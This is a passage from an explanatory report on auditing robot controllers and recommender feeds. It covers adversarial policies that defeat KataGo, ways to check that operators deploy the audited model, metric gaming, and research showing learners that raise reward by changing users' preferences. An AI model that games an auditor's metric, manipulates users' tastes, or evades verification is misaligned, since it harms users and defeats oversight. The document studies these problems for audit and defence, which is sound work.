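Li also ran controls to check that the procedure could detect a real benefit without reporting a false one. With artificial data in which the right command saved 20%, it approved the adapter. In the smaller test, Li planted savings that followed a pattern the adapter couldn't observe. With a threshold of 0.25%, three of ten such patterns produced a false finding of a benefit over the random mixture, and with a threshold of 1%, none did. This supports the choice of 1%, but with only ten patterns, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold could still be as high as 26%.

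The audit ran only in simulation and measured mechanical work at the joints rather than battery use, so the results may not hold for real robots. The same design would also suit a safety audit. An auditor could count falls instead of measuring work, and compare two releases of a policy instead of seven commands.

### How much testing rules out a rare failure?

Suppose a controller fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

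(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate above one per million miles takes about three million miles without a failure. The requirement rises to 4.7 million miles if one failure occurs and 6.3 million if two do. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, at 2,000 hours a week, would need about 29 years to rule out more than one failure per million hours. A controller that fails on average once every two million miles is twice as good as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing three million miles without a failure.

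These figures hold only if the runs are independent, the test conditions match those in use, and the policy doesn't change. An update can make the earlier miles irrelevant. Repeated runs in similar conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If a robot never fell in 960 test runs, the upper bound on its fall rate would be 0.3%. But if the runs came from 20 sets, and all the runs in a set were bound to turn out the same way, there would be only 20 independent results, and the bound would be 14%. A simulator can produce millions of miles cheaply, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulator.

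### Searching for failures

An auditor can find failures much faster by testing difficult situations, but the failure rate in those tests no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose one stair climb in 10,000 ends on a wet landing. An auditor tests 500 climbs with wet landings and 500 with dry ones, and the robot falls ten times, always on a wet landing. It fell in 1% of the tests, but wet landings cause only about two falls per million climbs in ordinary use (10/500 × 1/10,000). Even with no falls in 500 dry climbs, the fall rate on dry landings could still be as high as 6,000 per million.

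This correction works only because the auditor knows how common wet landings are in use. If a search program keeps adjusting the stairs, lighting and load until the robot falls, there may be nobody who knows how often that combination occurs. The search shows that the robot can fail this way, but the auditor needs other data to estimate how often it will.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacking programs could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, yet lost to human amateurs. The most effective attacker tricked KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal this weakness, because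 ordinary opponents don't play that way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses: KataGo's own training on examples of the attack, nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. Search measures how far the defender looked ahead before each move.

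| Defense | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

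The three defenses worked well against attacks the defender had already seen, and more search sometimes helped against new ones, but none reliably stopped a new attacker. After an operator fixes a failure, the auditor should therefore repeat the original test and also look for new attacks.

A rare failure matters more if someone would benefit from causing it. A robot's failures on wet stairs are usually accidental, so their frequency in ordinary use is a reasonable measure of the danger. But if a rival trader discovered a pattern of orders that made Aiden buy at bad prices, the rival could repeat it for as long as it worked.

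## Is the system under audit the one that is running?

An auditor might test a robot's policy for months and conclude that it is safe on stairs. That conclusion may not hold for the deployed robot, for three reasons. The operator may run a different model from the one it gave the auditor, update the model after the audit, or tune the system to score well on the auditor's metric without making it safer.

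### Commitments and hardware attestation

Some operators have a reason to swap models, such as the lower cost of running a smaller one, and others may install the wrong version by mistake. Behavioral tests can rarely confirm which policy is running, because two policies can act alike in every situation the auditor tries. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that for language models, too, testing for known threats can't confirm that a company serves the version its customers expect.

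The easiest safeguard is a cryptographic commitment. At the time of the audit, the operator hashes the weights file and gives the auditor the resulting fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the weights. An ordinary computer can hash a small policy with 250,000 four-byte weights, or one megabyte, in a few milliseconds. If the auditor later hashes the file on a robot and gets the same fingerprint, the file hasn't changed. The commitment should also cover the filter and the software that prepares the observations, since a change to either can alter the controller's behavior.

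Even if the file matches, the robot may not be using it to choose actions. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, because rounding every weight slightly alters the fingerprint as completely as replacing the whole policy.

Hardware attestation ties the fingerprint to a running program. Some processors can run software in an isolated, encrypted area that the rest of the machine can't read or change. When software starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses this for AI audits:

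1. The operator loads the encrypted model into the isolated area and the auditor loads the encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material.
2. The tests run there, and the chip signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the result.
3. When the model later goes into use, the software in the isolated area refuses to load any model whose hash doesn't match that record.
4. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the input, the model and the audit result.

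They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident was the audited one.

The prototype ran a language model without a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Newer hardware has much less overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured a slowdown of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which tested an older chip, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that two language models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens per second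 without the protection than with it.

For a controller, the delay before each action may matter more than the total output. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends work to the GPU. A decision that takes ten such steps is delayed by 0.12 milliseconds, which is negligible for a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds. Their figure is for data-center chips, though, and a robot's onboard computer may have no equivalent protection.

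Attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer and on the physical security of the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker fits a small device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes, and must also control the operating system. An outsider would find it hard to get both kinds of access, but an operator that runs its own machines already has them. A regulator that distrusts the operator may also need seals or inspections.

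An operator could also run the audited policy in the isolated area and ignore its output. To rule this out, the auditor has to match the signed decisions with outside records, such as the orders that reached an exchange.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that weights with a given fingerprint turned a given observation into a given action, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chipmaker. The operator writes the network's computation as equations over whole numbers and commits to the weights and every intermediate value. The operator then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. One standard method, the sumcheck protocol, checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

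*ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a design for systems that interpret wireless signals, shows what a proof for a controller could cover. Its proofs link an action to a registered model, a registered threshold for declining to act, and a time window that prevents anyone from reusing an old proof.

Proofs are slow to produce, though quick to check. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026), in *Jolt Atlas*, needed about 14 seconds on a laptop to prove one run of a network with 250,000 weights, and half a second to check the proof. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test in which proving 64 tokens from a language model took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long as generating them on the same machine. *Hermes Seal* (2026) cites proving times of 20 to 30 seconds for an image-recognition network, which it calls unacceptable for real-time use in a vehicle. But proving speed varies enormously with the method. Xia,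 Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a system from Attestable that proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, using one GPU.

A robot that acts 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour, and proving them all at 14 seconds each would take 29 days. Xia and colleagues suggest committing to computations as they happen and proving only a sample. If a different model made 1% of the decisions, checking 300 chosen at random afterwards would probably catch it, as with missing log records. Proving them would take 70 minutes.

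A faster method checks a few of the network's activations instead of the whole computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the activations of a run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof of a model with seven billion weights. The method assumes that models that behave differently have measurably different activations, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes its guarantee as probabilistic. The method might miss a policy that someone has altered only for rare situations.

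Even a full proof covers only the conditions written into its equations. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of one prover and found that a proof still passed after they changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weight values to the claim. They also warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large network compute no more than a much smaller one would, and the proof will still pass. The auditor therefore has to record the fingerprint of the weights it tested and require proofs for that fingerprint. Provers usually round the weights to whole numbers first, so the auditor should test the rounded version. Like a log, a valid proof doesn't show that the observation was real.

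An operator can also prove a property of the weights once per release, instead of proving individual decisions. The system in *Certified but Private* (2026) proves that small changes to a particular input can't change a network's answer. For networks with up to 2.9 million weights, the proof takes five minutes to generate and ten seconds to check.

### How far has an update moved the policy?

Once the operator updates the weights, the old fingerprint no longer matches, and the auditor needs to know whether the policy's behavior has changed enough to matter. One measure is disagreement, the average difference between the audited policy π and the updated policy π′ on a fixed set of m situations:

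D = (1/m) Σᵢ ½ Σₐ |π′(a | sᵢ) − π(a | sᵢ)|

If neither policy chooses at random, D is the share of situations in which they choose different actions. If an update to a trading algorithm raises the probability of one action from 0.12 to 0.20 and lowers that of another by the same amount, that situation contributes 0.08 to the average. With 10,000 randomly chosen situations and a true disagreement of 2%, the estimate of D has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

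The auditor should keep some of the situations secret so that the operator can't train the new policy to agree on them. It should also report the results for dangerous situations separately, because an overall figure can hide them. If wet stairs make up 2% of the set, an overall disagreement of 2% could mean that the robot now acts differently on every wet staircase.

Disagreement on a fixed set doesn't show whether the new policy reaches different situations. For that, the auditor can compare the share of time each policy spends in each state, d(s) and d′(s):

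S = ½ Σₛ |d′(s) − d(s)|

Suppose an inspection robot makes 100 decisions on each round, and an update changes only the third, so that the robot takes the stairs instead of the ramp. If the fixed set consists of the situations on the old round, the old and new policies disagree on only 1% of it, but the robot now spends 97% of its round in situations that the old policy never reached. Conversely, an update that makes a video feed often swap one clip for a near-identical one will show high disagreement, but users may end up in much the same situations.

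Before an update goes live, an auditor can measure how much the old and new policies disagree by giving both the same recorded situations. To measure how the update changes the situations the controller encounters, someone has to run the new policy in a simulator or a limited release.

Small updates can also add up to a large change without triggering a new audit. Suppose a regulator requires one whenever an update changes more than 5% of decisions compared with the previous version. An operator releases ten updates, each of which changes 2% of decisions, independently of the others and without reversing earlier changes. About 82% of decisions (0.98¹⁰) stay the same, so the policy now differs from the audited one on about 18% of decisions.

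If the regulator compares each version with the last audited one instead, the third update triggers a review, because 1 − 0.98³ is 5.9%. A policy that changed this much with each daily retraining would need a review after three days. Because the total depends on how the updates overlap, the auditor should measure it directly. If all ten updates changed the same decisions, the total would be at most 2%, and if each changed different ones, it would be 20%. The European securities regulator has a rule on accumulated changes to trading algorithms, while the test under the EU's AI Act is whether a change is a "substantial modification".

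Neither measure shows whether a change is harmful, and an unchanged policy can become unsafe if its surroundings change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore proposes continuous monitoring. The auditor turns a requirement into a measurable limit, such as a maximum fall rate, and keeps estimating the risk that the system exceeds it. Frequent checks need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm than a single audit. If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

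### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every update required a new audit, operators would have a reason to delay improvements, including safety fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices that use AI. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts, which a regulator could adapt for a walking robot:

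| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | What a robot's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining for new floor surfaces, with the same sensors, reward function and speed limit |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results it must achieve | Less than 5% disagreement with the audited policy, no more falls on wet or dry stairs, and a first release to 50 robots |
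| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, compared with the unmodified device | Whether training on gravel makes falls on wet tiles more likely |

The comparison with the unmodified device helps prevent the kind of drift described in the ten-update example. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so an operator couldn't use a plan for an inspection robot to have it start carrying patients.

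The scheme is harder to apply to controllers. Many AI medical devices analyze scans, so the manufacturer can test each update on scans with known diagnoses. A controller usually has no known correct action to be checked against, and its protocol would need to include tests of whole trajectories. If the policy retrains every day, the regulator would in effect be approving the retraining process and its release tests. The regulator should then be able to see the test results for every version, including versions that failed.

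### Testing from outside whether user content feeds training

An operator may also promise not to use certain data in its updates. Several AI companies say that, by default, they don't train on documents that business customers give their chat assistants. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, developed a way to test such a promise without seeing the training data. It works as follows:

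1. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and asks questions about them. The questions tell the assistant to include a distinctive string of characters if the marker is present.
2. The auditor tends to give better ratings to answers that include the string.
3. After the company updates the model, the auditor shows it new documents with and without the marker and measures how much the marker raises the log-probability of the string.

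If the company trained only on the questions, answers and ratings, the marker should have little effect. If it also trained on the documents, the model may have learned to connect the marker with the string.

The researchers tested this on small language models, training 100 on a dataset of questions about documents and 100 on a dataset of meeting summaries. In each group, half of the models had access to the documents. The auditor's examples made up 1% of the training data. With the threshold set so that 10% of the compliant models failed, the test caught 67% of the violators on the first dataset and 60% on the second. The first figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 33% to 77%. A more traditional test, which looks for memorized text, did no better than chance in a smaller comparison. Reinforcement learning mostly changes a model's style and preferences, and even those changes were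 weak, with only 17–23% of the reward model's bias reaching the final policy.

A positive result would justify demanding the training records, but it wouldn't prove a violation. If one company in ten broke its promise, a test that caught 67% of violators and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would be right about only 43% of the companies it flagged. An outside auditor also couldn't set the threshold as the researchers did, using 50 models known to be compliant. As a baseline, the auditor could perhaps use the model's response to similar markers that were never uploaded.

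The method suits chat assistants better than video feeds. It needs the model's log-probabilities, which some chat services reveal and feeds generally don't. The effect also nearly disappeared when the auditor's examples made up 0.1% of the training data. Feedback datasets for language models can be as small as 31,000 examples, so an auditor might reach 1% with a few hundred conversations. An auditor with test accounts could never supply 1% of the events that train a feed like YouTube's.

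### Certifying a metric that the platform can game

Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road, because the company had programmed them to recognize the tests. Something similar can happen with reinforcement learning without anyone intending it. If an operator adds the auditor's metric to the reward function, training pushes the policy towards anything that improves that metric, whether or not it reduces harm.

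*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies one form of this problem in recommenders. An auditor uses an automated detector to give each item a harm score from 0 to 1, then averages the scores of the items users see. But the same content can exist in several versions with different scores, so a platform can lower its average by favoring the low-scoring versions without reducing the amount of harmful content users see.

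Their solution is to group versions that have the same meaning and give every version the highest score in its group. Swapping one version for another then has no effect on the average, M. Let α be the lowest group score among the harmful groups, and H the share of recommendations that are harmful. Each harmful recommendation scores at least α, so M is at least αH. Dividing by α and allowing for labeling errors gives the guarantee:

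H ≤ M/α + η

where η is the largest share of recommendations that incorrect labels could affect. The guarantee holds for every mix of items the platform could show, whatever it is trying to maximize.

Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with an invented catalog of four harmless items and three harmful groups, each with two versions. The platform chooses the most profitable mix that keeps the metric at or below 0.20. All the labels are correct, so η is zero.

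| Score given to each version | Guaranteed limit on harmful share | Actual harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | None | 100% |
| The average in its group | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| The highest in its group | 23.5% | 7.4% |

In 500 randomly generated catalogs with the same limit, the harmful share averaged 100% when each version kept its own score and 11.6% when each version got the highest score in its group.

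The guarantee holds only if the auditor publishes the groups and the scoring rule before the platform responds, and the detector recognizes at least one version in every harmful group. If the highest score in one group is only 0.05, the limit becomes 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is useless because H can't exceed 1. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified.

The value of η must be a worst case, because even if 95% of the labels are correct, the platform could show only items from the other 5%. Grouping items can also introduce errors. If an auditor links A to B and B to C because each pair seems equivalent, A and C may still differ in how harmful they are.

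The guarantee doesn't cover new versions outside the published list, attempts by the platform to influence the rules, or sampling error when the auditor sees only some recommendations. Burnat and Davidson tested it only with invented scores and profits, so nobody yet knows what α and η would be on a real platform, or whether the resulting limit would be low enough to be useful.

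## How are recommender systems audited today?

The Digital Services Act's yearly audits apply to the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The process starts with the platform's own risk assessment. The text that the Council of the EU (2022) published before signature requires a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender's design affects each risk, take effective measures against it, and keep the supporting documents for three years.

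An audit firm checks whether the platform met its duties. The platform must give the firm access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain why if it couldn't check something. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify ignoring any recommendation. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

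The platform chooses the auditor. Under the Act, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months and must step down after ten consecutive years. The Act sets no minimum term, so a platform can replace an auditor after a critical report. X has changed auditors once, although that doesn't by itself show that it wanted a more lenient one.

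Vetted researchers can obtain internal data if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the matter and are studying systemic risks. They apply through a national regulator. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. Researchers can also ask for data that are already public on the platform. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that researchers' data access wasn't working properly at TikTok and some other platforms (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

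The Commission has the strongest powers. It can enter a platform's premises, copy records, question staff, and order the platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. It can also demand information from the audit firm. A platform can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover for refusing an inspection or giving misleading answers, and up to 6% for breaching its main duties.

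Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 relies on the communications regulator, Ofcom, rather than requiring a yearly outside audit. Ofcom can demand information, inspect premises and make a platform pay for a report by an expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves. It can also require a platform to run a test and let officials watch remotely, in real time, how its algorithms behave. This last power, which the European Act doesn't spell out, would be useful for auditing controllers because officials could ask to see how a feed responds to viewing histories they had prepared.

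### What the auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. They could inspect records and samples of code, watch staff at work, question managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves.

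These techniques come from financial auditing and check a control at one point in time. In finance, an approval step that works today will normally work tomorrow unless someone changes it. But a recommender that retrains every day can start behaving differently without anyone deciding to change it.

The auditors also checked the same duties in very different ways:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
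|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and found an influence | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't determine whether the options worked throughout the period |
| Show no profiling-based ads to users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without a method or an error rate | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of open Commission proceedings |
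| Target no ads with sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested that a filter blocked banned keywords |

EY's check at Meta would pass a switch that had no effect. Its check at YouTube was better, but it did not quantify the influence and compared outputs only immediately before and after the change. Suppose dieting videos make up 30% of a user's feed. The user asks for fewer, and the share falls to 10% the next day but climbs back to 28% within two weeks. An auditor who looked only at the first day would conclude that the control works.

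One reason KPMG gave for its doubts about TikTok was that it couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. A dated history of versions, with a working copy of each, would have let KPMG test the options in every version.

Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted they couldn't test something reached negative conclusions, while in other audits unsupported claims accompanied positive ones. TikTok came off worse because its auditors were candid about what they couldn't test. A regulator that counted positive opinions would therefore favor the least careful audits.

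Auditors can't safely rely on the explanations a platform shows its users. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok attached the reason "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. They recommend that auditors use simulated users to test what a recommender does.

The comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing. Auditors may also have improved their methods since. There has now been a second round of these yearly audits, and the reports from a third are due in late 2026.

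### The TikTok finding

The European Commission has tested a recommender itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes a "rabbit hole" effect. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor took effective measures against it.

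This finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. Ströbele Romero notes that these proceedings have no fixed deadline.

Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a spokesperson also said that the findings distort how the platform is built and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

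There is little public evidence about the EU's investigation of TikTok, which officials described to journalists. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They found that TikTok's methods for varying the feed didn't work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the team hadn't really needed the exact algorithm.

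That is plausible, since an auditor can measure how often a feed repeats a theme without seeing any code. But the number of videos alone doesn't show how precise the measurement was, because videos from the same account resemble each other. If each account supplies m videos with a correlation of ρ between them, n videos are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 20,000 videos came from 100 accounts with 200 videos each, and ρ were 0.3, they would be worth about 330. If they came from 2,000 accounts with ten videos each, they would be worth about 5,400.

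The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their systems to pass. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

TikTok's own public risk report for 2025 supports part of the Commission's case. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok acknowledges in the report that repeated viewing of permitted videos can harm well-being. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and extended use. It rated the category medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them, and readers can't tell how much the recommender contributed to either rating.

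TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of models that avoid recommending a run of similar videos. The risk report doesn't specify how many similar videos they allow. It cites removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence for the lower rating. Isola objects that the models work on videos that TikTok permits, so removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

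TikTok may have much better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they affected how long people stayed or what they searched for. An auditor should ask for results like these before designing any new test.

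The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would remove one cause of repetition, but a user who asks for dieting videos could still get hundreds of them. The Commission should therefore judge any change by how often users still get long runs of similar videos, and which users get them.

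### Measuring whether a feed changes what people want

The TikTok case concerns what the feed shows. A feed might also change what its users like, which is harder to measure because a viewing log mixes the two. Suppose that dieting videos rise from 10% to 40% of what a user watches. The user may have become more interested in dieting, or the feed may simply have offered more of these videos. A simple choice model separates the two explanations:

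odds of watching = odds of being offered × eᵈ

Here d measures how much more the user likes dieting videos than other videos. If the feed offered 10% dieting videos at first and 40% later, d was zero both times, so the user's tastes didn't change. If the feed offered 10% both times, d rose from zero to about 1.8. An auditor therefore needs to know which videos the user skipped as well as which they watched.

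Even a real change in d doesn't prove that the feed caused it, because people's tastes change anyway. The auditor also needs an estimate of how the same users would have changed with a different feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed making that estimate before a recommender goes live:

1. Train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences change in response to what they see.
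2. Use the model to simulate users under the new recommender.
3. Compare their predicted preferences with a reference, such as how they would have changed without the system's interference.
4. Penalize the recommender in training for moving users too far from that reference.

In their simulations, the model predicted preference shifts under new recommenders well, and the penalty prevented manipulative behavior while users stayed engaged. But the researchers could compare the estimates with the simulated users' true preferences, which an auditor of a real feed never sees. The user model also has the same coverage problem as any estimate from logs.

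Choosing the reference is harder. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might drift back towards dieting videos without any influence from the feed, and a listener who discovers jazz through recommendations may be glad of it. A penalty for moving away from "natural" preferences would permit the first change and discourage the second. Regulators would have to decide which changes count as harmful, and they can't resolve that by collecting more data.

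Another approach is to check whether training rewards a recommender for changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this incentive can remain under a short reward horizon, where the recommender gets no credit for what users do later. In the paper's test, one action earns more now and the other earns more at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always take the first. Some learners took the second when an outer training loop compared several copies and kept the most successful, because copies that improved their own future conditions scored better. In a toy recommender, strong learners trained this way raised their performance by changing who their users were and what those users liked.

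Platforms may have a similar outer loop. If engineers compare versions for a month and keep the one with the most engagement, they can select for a long-run effect on users even when the reward covers only a few hours. An auditor who asks for the discount γ should therefore also ask how the platform chooses between versions.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move learners between groups of users during training, so that a learner that changed its users wouldn't be the one to benefit. Their test takes few resources to run on a training method, but passing it doesn't show that a deployed feed leaves its users unchanged, because a feed can alter people's tastes without any incentive to do so.

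Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating Algorithmic Filtering on Social Media*, proposed an audit that needs only black-box access. The regulator writes a rule of the form "the feed should be similar for inputs x and x′", where the two inputs might describe the same user with different political leanings. The auditor collects a feed for each input and runs a statistical test of whether a very impressionable reader would draw different conclusions from them. If the test detects no difference, the platform passes. Cen and Shah also found conditions under which the platform loses little by following the rule, especially when it has varied content to choose from.

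For TikTok, x could be a history with 20 dieting videos and x′ the same history without them. Personalization should make the two feeds differ somewhat, so the rule would have to cover only sensitive themes. The test also compares the feeds at only one moment, so a feed could pass it every day and still move its users a little further each week.

Later theoretical work has made choosing a reference look harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful.

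Field experiments have made more progress because they measure attitudes directly. For example, Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found that switching people to the algorithmic feed changed their political views. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. About 1,200 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days. People who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. An auditor could use this method to test a proposed change to a feed, but only in a web browser and on people who agree to take part.

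### Finding the stage responsible

If an audit shows that a feed recommended something harmful, the next step is to find which part of the system to fix. Testing by disabling one part at a time can miss the cause. If two candidate generators both nominate a harmful video, switching off either one leaves the video in the feed, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, published a method in September that deals with this overlap:

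1. The auditor specifies the disputed recommendation, the parts that may be switched off, who owns each one, and which later stages must run again.
2. The auditor reruns the pipeline with every combination of those parts switched on and off. Nine generators give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.
3. For each part, the auditor looks for the smallest number of other changes, k, that leave the outcome as it was but make this part decisive.

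Under Chockler and Halpern's standard definition, the part's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k). In the example, once one generator is off, whether the video appears depends on the other, so k is 1 and each generator's degree of responsibility is ½.

The method can also explain why an item is missing. In a test with real viewing histories and a reconstructed recommender, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th for one user, outside the ten films displayed. One of the nine generators, SimpleX-I2I, had never nominated the film, and switching it off alone changed nothing. Switching off three other generators still left the film missing, but switching off SimpleX-I2I as well moved it up to sixth. This gave SimpleX-I2I a degree of responsibility of ¼ for the film's absence.

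A generator can keep out a film it never considered because the step that merges the generators' lists adds up votes from all of them:

score(i) = Σ wᵣ / (b + rankᵣ(i))

The sum runs over the generators that nominated item i, and wᵣ is the weight of generator r. With b = 60 and equal weights of 1, a film that one generator ranks 60th scores 1/120, or 0.0083. A second film that two generators each rank 150th scores 2/210, or 0.0095, so it places higher. Removing one of those two generators halves the second film's score and drops it below the first.

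Li and colleagues applied the method to 258,809 cases from three public datasets. Only 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the setup, had a responsible part among those examined. More than 92% of the time, a responsible part became decisive only after at least one other change, so switching off parts one at a time found at most 7.5% of them. Some pairs of merging rules gave different outcomes in under 2.4% of cases, but for the same missing items, 21% to 54% of the generators responsible under either rule were responsible under only one of the two. An auditor who reruns a case with an approximate copy of the merging step could therefore blame the wrong team.

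The method isn't ready for a regulator to use on a real platform. The researchers tested generators and one rule for dividing places among them, but they didn't test the ranker. That omission may explain many of the cases in which they found no responsible part. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so 30 parts would need more than a billion reruns per case. It is also debatable whether a company should have to fix a generator that matters only after three others are switched off. The degree of responsibility helps an auditor decide where to look first, but it doesn't establish fault.

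### What the law can already compel

The Digital Services Act already covers much of what an auditor needs to see, but less of what the platform must record or build before an audit.

| What the auditor needs | Power that covers it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function and state definition | Regulators can make a platform explain its recommender's design, logic and testing | No express duty to keep a dated history of changes |
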